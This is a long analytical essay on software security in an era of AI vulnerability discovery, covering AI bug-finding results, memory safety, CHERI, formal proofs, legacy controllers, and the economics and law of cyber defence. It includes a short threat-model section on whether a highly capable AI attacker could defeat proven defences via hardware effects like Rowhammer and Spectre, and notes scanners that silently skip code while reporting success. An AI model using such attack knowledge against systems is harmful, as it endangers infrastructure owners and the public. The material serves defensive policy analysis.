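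The results for open-source software look less impressive, because finding a flaw is only the first step in a long process. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many without an outside review, and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Companies that scan their own code can move faster. Anthropic says customers used one of its weaker models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

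Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck thinks the project has fallen short of the expectations set at its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and only two that attackers are known to have used. It also reports far fewer fixes than the dashboard, 217, because it counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger.

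Garrity is right that few of the fixes have arrived. The low number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence that the findings don't matter, because attackers never use most published flaws, whoever finds them, and the project succeeds when maintainers patch a flaw before attackers learn of it.

The disagreement about quality is partly about what counts as a vulnerability. In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent 45 reported vulnerabilities to curl, Stenberg's data transfer program. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four. One of those four recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 91% of the reports identified a real problem, close to Anthropic's 94%. Only 11% identified a vulnerability by curl's standards, which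 the team had recently tightened, but a maintainer has to read all 45 reports whichever measure is used.

### Do the flaws run out?

If a program contains a limited number of flaws, a long enough search will find them all. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all".

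The question of whether finding and fixing flaws makes software more secure is older than AI. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) recounts that Eric Rescorla examined the flaws found in two widely used web servers and saw that people were discovering them at a roughly steady rate. The rate should have fallen if the supply had been running low, so Rescorla concluded that finding and fixing flaws might not improve security much. But people searched slowly then, so the steady rate may only have shown that they had barely started looking.

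There is a way to estimate how many flaws are left, borrowed from biologists who count fish. Suppose two independent searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common. The total is then roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If two searches of a program find 100 and 80 flaws, and 40 of them appear in both, the program has about 200 flaws, of which 60 are still undiscovered. If only four appear in both, it has about 2,000. Duplicate reports therefore suggest that the supply of undiscovered flaws is shrinking, and Glasswing has many duplicates. VulnCheck's count of them in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, though such a sudden jump may reflect a change in bookkeeping. The estimate also assumes that the searches are independent, but many researchers use the same few AI models, which find the same flaws, so it understates how many remain.

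Events at curl in 2026 show that AI security tools can find nothing in code that still has vulnerabilities. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's security tool listed no issues. Then AISLE, a security startup, ran its own system on the code. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports 29 submissions within a day or so, which yielded six confirmed vulnerabilities. Fort works for AISLE, but Stenberg published the counts himself. By late October curl was receiving about ten reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for publication, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Anthropic's 45 reports came two weeks later.

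Some of these blind spots are in the ordinary software around the model. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined the code of several AI scanners. One analyses only the highest-ranked parts of a program, up to a limit, and skips the rest without telling the user. Another compares each finding with its old records. If a programmer accidentally reintroduces a flaw that the records list as fixed, the scanner leaves it out of the report and the scan still counts as successful.

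The age of newly found flaws, which Stenberg proposed looking at in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), is a better test than the number of flaws. Once the tools have found nearly everything old, the only flaws left to find should be ones that programmers added recently. When he checked in April, the average age in curl had not begun to fall. He notes that curl is only one project, and the check is now more than half a year old, but anyone with a record of their flaws can repeat it.

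Firefox is the best candidate for a program that is running out of flaws, but even there the evidence is ambiguous. After Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in spring, an OpenAI model found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The smaller number may not mean that fewer flaws remain, because nobody has published how hard each model searched, and some of the 81 may have been introduced after the spring search. Counts of published fixes don't settle the question either. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each internally found memory flaw instead of grouping them, so the totals would rise even if the browser had not changed.

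Programmers also keep adding flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the supply as a pool that new code refills. In a simplified version, let $U$ be the number of undiscovered flaws, $h$ the number that new code adds per month, and $d$ the share that people find per month. The pool stops shrinking when discoveries equal additions, which happens at

$$U = \frac{h}{d}$$

In the earlier example, with ten new flaws a month and a discovery rate of 20%, the pool settles at 50 flaws. If AI helps programmers write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, the pool settles at 150, and maintainers have 30 flaws a month to fix instead of ten. Better search makes the pool smaller, but in the long run the repair work depends only on how many flaws programmers add.

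There is some evidence that AI tools are adding more flaws to software. In summer 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 308 people who work on software security. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 58% said their organisations were releasing code faster than security review could keep up, and 60% said AI tools had increased the number of outside components in their code. The article is by the head of a company that sponsored the survey and sells vetted components, and the survey measured respondents' impressions rather than counting flaws. At Firefox, security fixes now take up 27% of engineering effort, up from about 10% a year ago, according to 何's *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (2026).

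For security, though, defenders only need to find the flaws that attackers' tools can find, and to find them first. The lag between closed and open-weight models should give developers who scan regularly time to do that. The curl case limits this argument, since a small company's system found what the leading models had missed, and an attacker's could do the same. Developers should therefore use several different tools, which will be hard for those who can't keep up with the reports from even one.

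### Memory errors and the languages that prevent them

Roughly two-thirds of the vulnerability records published on Anthropic's dashboard concern errors in memory use, similar to older figures of about 70% for serious flaws at Microsoft and in Google's Chrome browser. Developers who could rule out such errors would not have to find them one by one.

The classic example is a buffer overflow. A program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, and somebody sends 200. In C, nothing stops the program from copying all 200, so the last 136 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That may be the address of the next instruction the program should run. An attacker who chooses the bytes carefully can replace that address and make the computer run their own commands. The Code Red and Slammer worms both broke into computers this way.

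Memory-safe languages prevent programs from reading or writing past the end of a buffer, or using memory after releasing it. Java and Python check every access while the program runs, which slows it somewhat. Rust does much of the checking during compilation, and its compiler rejects a program that might use memory after releasing it. Rust checks a buffer's length while the program runs only if necessary. Doing fewer checks at that stage makes Rust fast enough to replace C in operating systems.

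Google has the most informative results. In 2019, memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system. Google then began writing new parts in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. The share fell to 24% in 2024, and in November 2025 Google announced that it had dropped below 20%. In about 5 million lines of Rust, its engineers had found one potential memory vulnerability, which they fixed before release. Google's old C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines, so the difference in density is

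$$\frac{1{,}000}{1/5} = 5{,}000$$

Google rounds this down to more than a thousandfold. Researchers have had less time to examine the Rust code, and the comparison predates the strongest AI bug-finding tools. But the Rust code would need to contain thousands of undiscovered flaws to close the gap.

Leaving old code in place worked well because most of the danger from memory flaws was in recently written code. Google found that the density of these flaws falls as code ages, because people gradually find and fix them. Five-year-old code had between a third and a seventh the flaw density of new code. Changing the language used for new code therefore removed the main source of these flaws. AI searches that find decades-old flaws, as with PHP, weaken this argument for leaving old code alone.

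At Google, changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and engineers had to withdraw them about a quarter as often. But programmers have to learn Rust first, and a small manufacturer of pump controllers may have nobody who knows it.

Rust has limits too. Programmers sometimes have to switch off its checks in marked sections of low-level programs, for example to access hardware directly. Anthropic's list includes a serious memory error in Firecracker, Amazon's Rust program for separating customers' workloads. It also includes many flaws unrelated to memory, such as missing login checks and forgeable signatures, which programmers can introduce in any language.

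Old C code could be translated into Rust instead of replaced. Simple automatic translators have existed for years, but they preserve C's unsafe patterns and produce Rust with most of the safety checks switched off. A good translator has to work out things that C code doesn't record, such as how long each buffer is and which part of the program should release it. DARPA started a programme called TRACTOR in 2024 to automate this. Language models are well suited to the task because they can guess what the programmer intended, but their guesses still need checking. Running the old and new versions on the same millions of inputs will reveal most differences, but it may miss undocumented behaviour that matters only once a year in a program that runs a water plant.

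### Chips that check every access

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, moves the checks into the processor. In an ordinary computer, a pointer is a number giving the address where some data begins. Under CHERI, it also carries the limits of the memory it can be used to access, and the processor stops the program if it tries to use the pointer outside those limits. A hidden tag, which ordinary instructions can't set, prevents an attacker from forging a pointer. In the buffer overflow above, the processor would stop the copy at byte 65.

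Old C programs need only small changes to work with CHERI. Cambridge researchers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software and had to change only about 1,600 of them (0.026%). Microsoft's security team estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory flaws reported to the company in 2019.

CHERI requires new chips. Arm, the British chip designer, produced an experimental one in 2022, and a few small companies sell or plan commercial versions, mostly for embedded devices. No major phone or server processor has it yet. CHERI also usually stops a program when it detects an error, which is a bigger problem for infrastructure than for office computers. An attacker who could have taken over a controller can still crash it, perhaps repeatedly, so the plant needs a way to restart safely or keep running without it.

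### What a mathematical proof guarantees

A proof can show that a program works for every possible input, not just the ones somebody tested. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the code can never do anything else. A small checking program verifies each step of the proof.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what every other program can access. In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, completed a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C match their specification, which rules out buffer overflows. The proof exposed 144 bugs after testing had found 16. Later proofs showed that the kernel prevents one program from reading or changing another's data unless the system's configuration allows it.

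All of these guarantees assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that the start-up code and some hand-written machine instructions are correct. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine code, was correct. Later work removed that assumption for some processors. The proofs don't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

DARPA tested the approach on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS, which included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers put seL4 on its mission computer. They moved the rest of the software, which they did not prove correct, into compartments that the kernel kept apart. One compartment held an ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. Professional hackers started with full control of that compartment and eventually attacked from it while the helicopter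 was flying. They could crash the compartment but could not get out of it or disturb the flight.

This is segmentation inside a single computer, with a proof that the parts stay separate. The hackers had limited time, so their failure is weaker evidence than the proof. The test is useful mainly because it shows that a small verified part can protect a large unverified one, which makes the method practical for a system that nobody could verify completely.

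Such proofs had been rare because they took so much labor. The part of the proof specific to seL4 took about 11 person-years, or one person-year for every 790 lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel's 40 million lines would take about 50,000 person-years, and the true figure would be higher because the parts of a large program interact.

AI has started to change this. It is unusually well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects a wrong proof, however convincing, so nobody has to trust the model. *A benchmark for vericoding*, published in September 2025, tested ordinary language models on thousands of specifications, each requiring code and a proof that the code met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny (a language that automates much of the proving), 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to do more of the proving itself.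 On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

Most of those tasks were short functions, and a kernel is far harder. In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, described a larger project in which an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. The agent also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Specialists would once have spent months on that. No comparable figures exist yet for proving a whole operating system or an industrial controller correct, so any new estimate of the cost per line would be a guess.

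As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. The zlib theorem, for instance, doesn't limit memory use, so a program could satisfy it and still let a malicious file use up all the machine's memory. Someone has to think of every property that matters and state it correctly. An AI can suggest some of these properties, but the proof checker can't verify that they match what the owner wanted.

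### Can a sufficiently capable AI get past any defence?

Many people suspect that this effort is pointless in the long run, because an AI much cleverer than any human would always find a way in. Attackers have got past most defences so far, and AISI's models broke through a network that competent people had secured.

The objection is wrong about proven properties, because even a more intelligent attacker can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. The strongest possible chess player cannot checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop, because those pieces allow no checkmate position. Likewise, if a kernel provably rejects every attempt to write outside a program's memory, a cleverer attacker cannot find an input that makes such a write succeed.

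A very capable attacker would look for whatever the proof leaves out. A 2017 study of three formally verified distributed systems found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the proof tools or the places where proved code met unproved code. Proofs also assume that the chip behaves as described, and hardware attacks can defeat that assumption. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory rows so often that electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. Spectre, disclosed in 2018, extracts secrets by exploiting the way processors guess what to do next. An AI might discover more such effects.

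Most intruders use simpler methods. The FortiGate intruder logged in with weak passwords. The attackers who disrupted American waterworks in July used the controllers as their manufacturer had designed them. Those controllers accepted commands from anyone, so a proof that they met their specification would not have stopped the attack. A proof also doesn't help if an employee gives a password to a caller whose voice sounds familiar, or if a network accepts a route that its owner never signed.

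Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can exploit a memory flaw on 30% of machines and a bad password or setting on 15%, independently of each other. Then

$$v = 1 - 0.70 \times 0.85 \approx 40\%$$

If developers eliminated every memory flaw, $v$ would fall to 15%. A worm that could reach 20 others from each infected machine would still spread, since $R = 20 \times 0.15 = 3$. The owner would still need to segment the network, but could stop the worm by letting each machine reach six others, which gives $R = 6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$. Before, the limit was two. Many office networks could work with a limit of six, but very few could work with a limit of two.

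### Equipment that cannot be updated

These methods improve new versions of software, but a lot of infrastructure will never receive one. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, which let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a server's identity. It found another in open62541, which industrial equipment uses to exchange data. The maintainers of both have published fixes, but each manufacturer has to build them into its own devices. If a manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting a model, those devices keep a flaw that anyone can now look up.

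Replacing old controllers is slow. If controllers last 20 years and owners replace them at an even rate, half of today's will still be running ten years after manufacturers begin selling only safe ones. Early purchases of safe controllers also don't benefit later buyers who share a network with the old machines.

Some old software can move to a more secure system, as it did in the helicopter. An engineer can run the old control program unchanged in a compartment on a new computer, with a proved kernel between it and the network. This works if the program can run on the new hardware and somebody can test it thoroughly before it controls anything. If a controller's software is fixed in the device, the owner can put a small gateway in front that lets through only the few commands the plant uses, such as a request for the water level, and blocks changes to the controller's program. A gateway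 that does so little needs little enough code to write in a memory-safe language and perhaps to prove correct. The owner must be able to update the gateway, or the plant will have the same problem again in a few years.

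## Who pays for security, and what the law requires

Owners pay for protections such as a gateway for an old controller, a segmented network or an offline backup, but much of the benefit goes to other people. In June 2024, hackers attacked a company that runs pathology services for the NHS. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* reports that more than 11,000 appointments and procedures were postponed and that the attack contributed to a patient's death. Most of this harm fell on patients and hospitals, but a supplier deciding whether to buy better security compares the price with its own expected losses.

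Customers could pay extra for secure products, but they usually can't tell which products are secure. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in 2025 that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives to do so are too weak (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*).

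### A model of two firms

Kunreuther and Heal's *Interdependent Security* (2003) examines when a firm will pay for protection if its safety also depends on other firms. In the paper's main example, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from another airline, as happened in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. Firms with connected networks have a similar problem.

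Suppose two firms are connected, and each can pay $c$ to secure itself. A firm's first breach costs it $L$, and a second adds nothing. An unsecured firm suffers a direct breach with probability $p$ and infects its partner with probability $q$. Securing a firm prevents direct breaches but not infection from its partner.

If its partner is secure, a firm saves $pL$ on average by investing, so it invests if $c < pL$. If its partner is not secure, the same protection is worth less. With probability $q$ the infection arrives anyway, and then keeping out the direct attack has saved nothing. The firm therefore invests only if

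$$c < p\,(1-q)\,L$$

When the cost lies between the two limits, each firm's best choice depends on what the other does. Take a loss of $1 million, a 10% chance of a direct breach, a 20% chance of infection and a cost of $90,000. The limits are then $100,000 with a secure partner and $80,000 with an unsecured one. A firm's expected total cost is:

| | Partner invests | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
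| **Firm invests** | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| **Firm does not** | $100,000 | $280,000 |

The $280,000 consists of $100,000 for the direct risk and $180,000 for infection, which adds to the damage only in the 90% of cases without a direct breach. With a secure partner, a firm saves $10,000 by investing. With an unsecured partner, it loses $10,000. So either both invest or neither does, and two identical pairs of firms can end up paying $90,000 each or $280,000 each. (For computer viruses, Kunreuther and Heal assume that $q$ is no larger than $p$. It can be larger if intruders often pass through one firm to reach another without harming the first.)

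If security costs more than $100,000, neither firm will invest, whatever the other does. Yet at any cost up to $280,000, both would be better off if they both invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust between the firms doesn't solve it, because each gains by letting the other pay.

More partners make things worse. With $k$ unsecured partners, the limit falls to

$$p\,(1-q)^k\,L$$

With ten partners, the firm in the example would invest only if security cost less than about $10,700, and that threshold approaches zero as the network grows. Airlines keep more of their incentive to invest because a bomb in a bag can destroy only one plane, whereas a virus can infect every partner.

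Real firms can also protect themselves against their partners, which the model leaves out. If segmentation cut the chance of infection from 20% to 5%, the two-firm limit with an unsecured partner would rise to $95,000, so a firm facing a cost of $90,000 would invest whatever its partner did.

### What moves firms to the better outcome

When investing in security costs $90,000, a credible promise is enough to get both firms to invest, since each wants to invest once it believes the other will. The UK government tried something like this in July 2026 with a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. More than 60 organisations signed it, including Microsoft UK and Vodafone, according to *Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* (Muncaster, 2026). An industry association can go further by having its members refuse to connect with anyone who breaks its rules. When investing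 costs $150,000, though, a firm that signed a pledge would save money by breaking it.

A fine for staying unsecured can get both firms to invest in either case. If security costs $90,000, a fine of slightly more than $10,000 makes investing the better choice even with an unsecured partner. Both firms then invest, so neither pays the fine. A subsidy of the same size has the same effect, but the government has to pay it to both firms. If security costs $150,000, the fine or subsidy must exceed $70,000.

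A regulator may not have to make every firm invest in security. Suppose 11 connected firms have the same risks as before, and security costs $60,000. A firm with two unsecured partners will spend up to $64,000 on security, and a firm with three will spend up to $51,200. If a rule makes eight firms invest, each of the other three has only two unsecured partners and will invest voluntarily. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping when the firms differ. The possibility of tipping is an argument for regulating widely connected suppliers first.

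### European law

The EU regulates both the makers of products and the operators of services. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Manufacturers report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Before the requirement took effect, companies shared such information mainly by choice, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

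Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers will have to sell products with no known exploitable flaws and a secure default configuration, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Regulators can fine them up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A new industrial controller that accepts commands from anyone who connects to it would be hard to reconcile with these rules. But the Act will do little for old equipment, because a controller sold before 11 December 2027 is covered only by the reporting duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it.

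NIS2, a 2022 EU directive, covers operators in 18 sectors, including energy, water, health and telecommunications. They must manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and give a first warning of serious incidents within 24 hours. Fines for the most important operators can reach €10 million or 2% of turnover, and managers can be held personally responsible. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and 23 of the 27 missed the deadline. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025.

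### British law

Britain still relies on 2018 regulations covering energy, transport, health, drinking water and some digital services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before the House of Lords, would add data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and firms that control large amounts of electricity demand, such as demand from car chargers. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, such as the NHS's pathology company. This matches the advice to start with widely connected firms.

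Operators would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, even if the intruder has not yet disrupted anything. The current rules do not require a hospital to report hackers who are inside its systems but have not yet locked them. The Record reports that the government could also order operators to act on an urgent threat, for instance by isolating high-risk systems. Most of the new duties need further regulations after the bill passes, so they will not apply for some time.

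The UK government estimates that the law would cost less than £150 million a year and that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. On those figures, the law would pay for itself if it prevented about 1% of the damage. It covers only part of the economy, so it would have to prevent a larger share of the damage in that part. But the £14.7 billion includes only losses to businesses, and the Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that one attack on critical infrastructure could add more than £30 billion to government borrowing.

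The UK government has continued to expand its plans. In August, ministers suggested a ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott (2026) in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. An amendment of 19 October is meant to help the government find out how security incidents involving AI happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

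*Britain advances restrictions on ransomware payments* (Business Quarter, 4 December 2026) reported plans to stop public bodies and critical infrastructure operators from paying ransoms. Paying a ransom helps the victim but funds attacks on others, so the logic is the same as in the two-firm model. But a ban could keep a hospital without good backups out of action for longer, so it would be safer to fund recovery first.

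### American law

American rules vary widely between sectors. Large electricity companies have had mandatory cybersecurity standards since 2008 and can be fined more than $1 million a day for violating them. Water utilities have no comparable standards. A 2018 law requires those serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, but does not specify which precautions they must take.

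In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, and two water industry associations joined them. They argued that the EPA had skipped the proper rulemaking procedure and that small systems could not afford to comply. A court suspended the order in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. The Iranian-affiliated campaign against water utilities' controllers began in November.

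The rule came too late to prevent that campaign, but it might have reduced the damage in July 2026. States inspect most community water systems every three years, so most would have been inspected by then. Inspectors could have found the weakness by asking whether a controller was reachable from the internet, although some owners did not know about their own modems.

Federal support shrank during 2025, when CISA lost about a third of its staff and stopped funding a centre that had given state and local governments free warnings and monitoring. The centre began charging for membership, which is hardest on the smallest towns. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that support for minimum standards and more money for utilities grew after the July attacks.

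The US also regulates telephone companies' security more loosely than Britain does. Britain's Telecommunications Security Act of 2021 lets the regulator fine operators up to 10% of their turnover, and its code of practice covers signalling traffic from other networks. In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon hacks, the US communications regulator ruled that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks. In November it reversed the ruling and said it would rely on the carriers' voluntary commitments.

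### Liability for insecure software

If an unsecured firm had to pay for the damage it caused its partner, it would count that damage as its own. In the two-firm example, a firm with a secure partner would then pay up to $(p+q)L$ for security, which is $300,000 rather than $100,000. But proving who caused the loss is difficult. Investigators needed many months to trace the Lockerbie bag, and tracing an intrusion through several companies' networks can be just as hard, particularly if nobody kept logs.

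Making software vendors liable avoids some of that difficulty, since a flaw in a product is easier to attribute than an infection. Vendors' contracts now usually exclude such claims. A revised EU directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, makes vendors liable without proof of negligence for defective software, including defects caused by missing security updates. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury, damage to private property or lost data, so a waterworks could not use the directive to recover the cost of replacing its controllers.

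A British parliamentary committee called for software developers to be liable for avoidable vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Report Proposes Liability For Software Provider Insecurity*. The committee was responding partly to the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches. Martin notes that the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has opposed such measures as a threat to innovation.

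The Trump administration has withdrawn several security requirements for companies that sell software to the government. US liability proposals stalled over how to define the care a developer must take. The definition matters because every large program has flaws, and a court could treat any of them as negligence in hindsight. Cheap AI scanning may make the standard easier to define, since a vendor could be expected to scan its code with good tools before each release and fix the serious findings within a set time.

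### What insurance can do

An insurer can reward precautions with a lower premium. But if each firm has its own insurer, the insurer of a firm with an unsecured partner can offer only an $80,000 discount for security that costs $90,000. An insurer that covered both firms could require both to invest and give each a $100,000 discount. Kunreuther and Heal therefore favour a single insurance programme in principle. Competing insurers could achieve nearly the same result by all requiring the same basic precautions.

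Insurance works less well against widespread failures, because thousands of customers may claim at once. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya worm. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and settled in 2024 after losing in court. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. This exclusion protects insurers from ruin but leaves the largest losses with victims or taxpayers.

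### Paying the people who maintain shared software

Open-source maintainers sell nothing, so neither fines nor liability can finance their work. Quintin, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation two days after the PHP emergency, argued that it showed the danger of relying on a few volunteers to maintain such software in their free time. He wants corporations to contribute money and people.

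Funding for open-source software is very unevenly spread. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which also supports widely used software, took in $2.4 million. Most users pay nothing, although by one estimate companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

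Suppose 10,000 companies would each save $2,000 a year if a project had a security team costing $1 million. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would pay $1 million to save $2,000. Contributions of $100 each would cover the team, if somebody could collect them. The case for public money is therefore stronger than Quintin's appeal to corporations suggests. Germany has paid for open-source maintenance from its federal budget since 2022, and both curl and PHP have received some of that money.

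The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written. Companies that profit from the software should therefore contribute some paid labour, but maintainers will also receive more reports when they already have too many. Paying people who can check those reports is probably more urgent than paying to find more flaws.

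### What small utilities can afford

The US has about 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve fewer than 3,300 people. If a firewall, a secure gateway and a contractor's time cost a hypothetical $20,000 per system, a town with 5,000 households would pay $4 per household, but a village with 100 would pay $200. The whole sector would need $1 billion. These figures cover only the first purchase, but they suggest that the country could afford basic protection even though some villages could not pay for it themselves.

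Hiring security staff is a bigger problem for small utilities than buying equipment. One small utility can't afford a specialist who costs $120,000 a year, but 20 could share one for $6,000 each. An independent expert should test the specialist's standard design before all 20 utilities adopt it, so that they don't all have the same weakness.

Governments can do some security work centrally. Britain's NCSC already scans internet-connected devices and warns owners about exposed ones, and the October budget gave it £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure. Business Quarter also reports £90 million for the security of small and medium-sized firms.

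Going beyond the basics costs far more. In January 2025, the US health department proposed requiring hospitals, insurers and their contractors to use a second login factor, segment their networks and plan to restore vital systems within 72 hours. It estimated the cost at $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, or $33 billion over five years. The attack on Change Healthcare cost its parent company about $3 billion, so the rule would have to prevent 11 such attacks in those five years to break even on that measure. The comparison leaves out the losses to medical practices that went unpaid and patients who waited, which a private company also leaves out of its own calculations.

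### The case against mandates

Critics object first to the burden of complying with several sets of rules at once. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) describes security chiefs who must follow overlapping British and European rules. During an incident, the same few people may have to contain the attack and write separate reports about it for different authorities, all within 24 hours. Governments could reduce this burden without weakening security by accepting one another's forms.

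A more serious objection is that firms will buy compliance instead of security. If the two firms in the model each spend their $90,000 on paperwork that stops no attacks, each expects to lose $370,000 instead of $280,000. Some evidence supports this worry. The US and EU both have rules requiring lists of the components in a program, yet Zorz reports that the vast majority of open-source applications don't come with one. Such a list also doesn't show whether anybody still maintains the components.

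A 2020 government review found that Britain's 2018 regulations were raising standards, but more in some sectors than in others. An independent report cited by the UK government found that 95% of critical infrastructure organisations had a data breach in 2024. This shows that regulation does not guarantee security, though a data breach can be minor, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the regulations.

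Mandatory reporting also creates a new target for attackers, because ENISA's platform will hold details of flaws that have no patch yet. The EU limits the danger by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and national authorities can delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission. Other attackers could still use these details if they breached the platform.

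These objections are good reasons to choose rules carefully, but they don't change the result of the two-firm model. Without a rule, a subsidy or a trusted agreement, sensible firms can remain at a cost of $280,000 each when they could have paid $90,000. The most promising rules target a known cause of break-ins and are easy for an outsider to check. A ban on controllers that anyone on the internet can reach meets both tests, since a regulator can scan for most of them. Segmentation is harder to check from outside, so a rule requiring it needs inspectors who try to move from one part of the network to another, and a budget to pay them.
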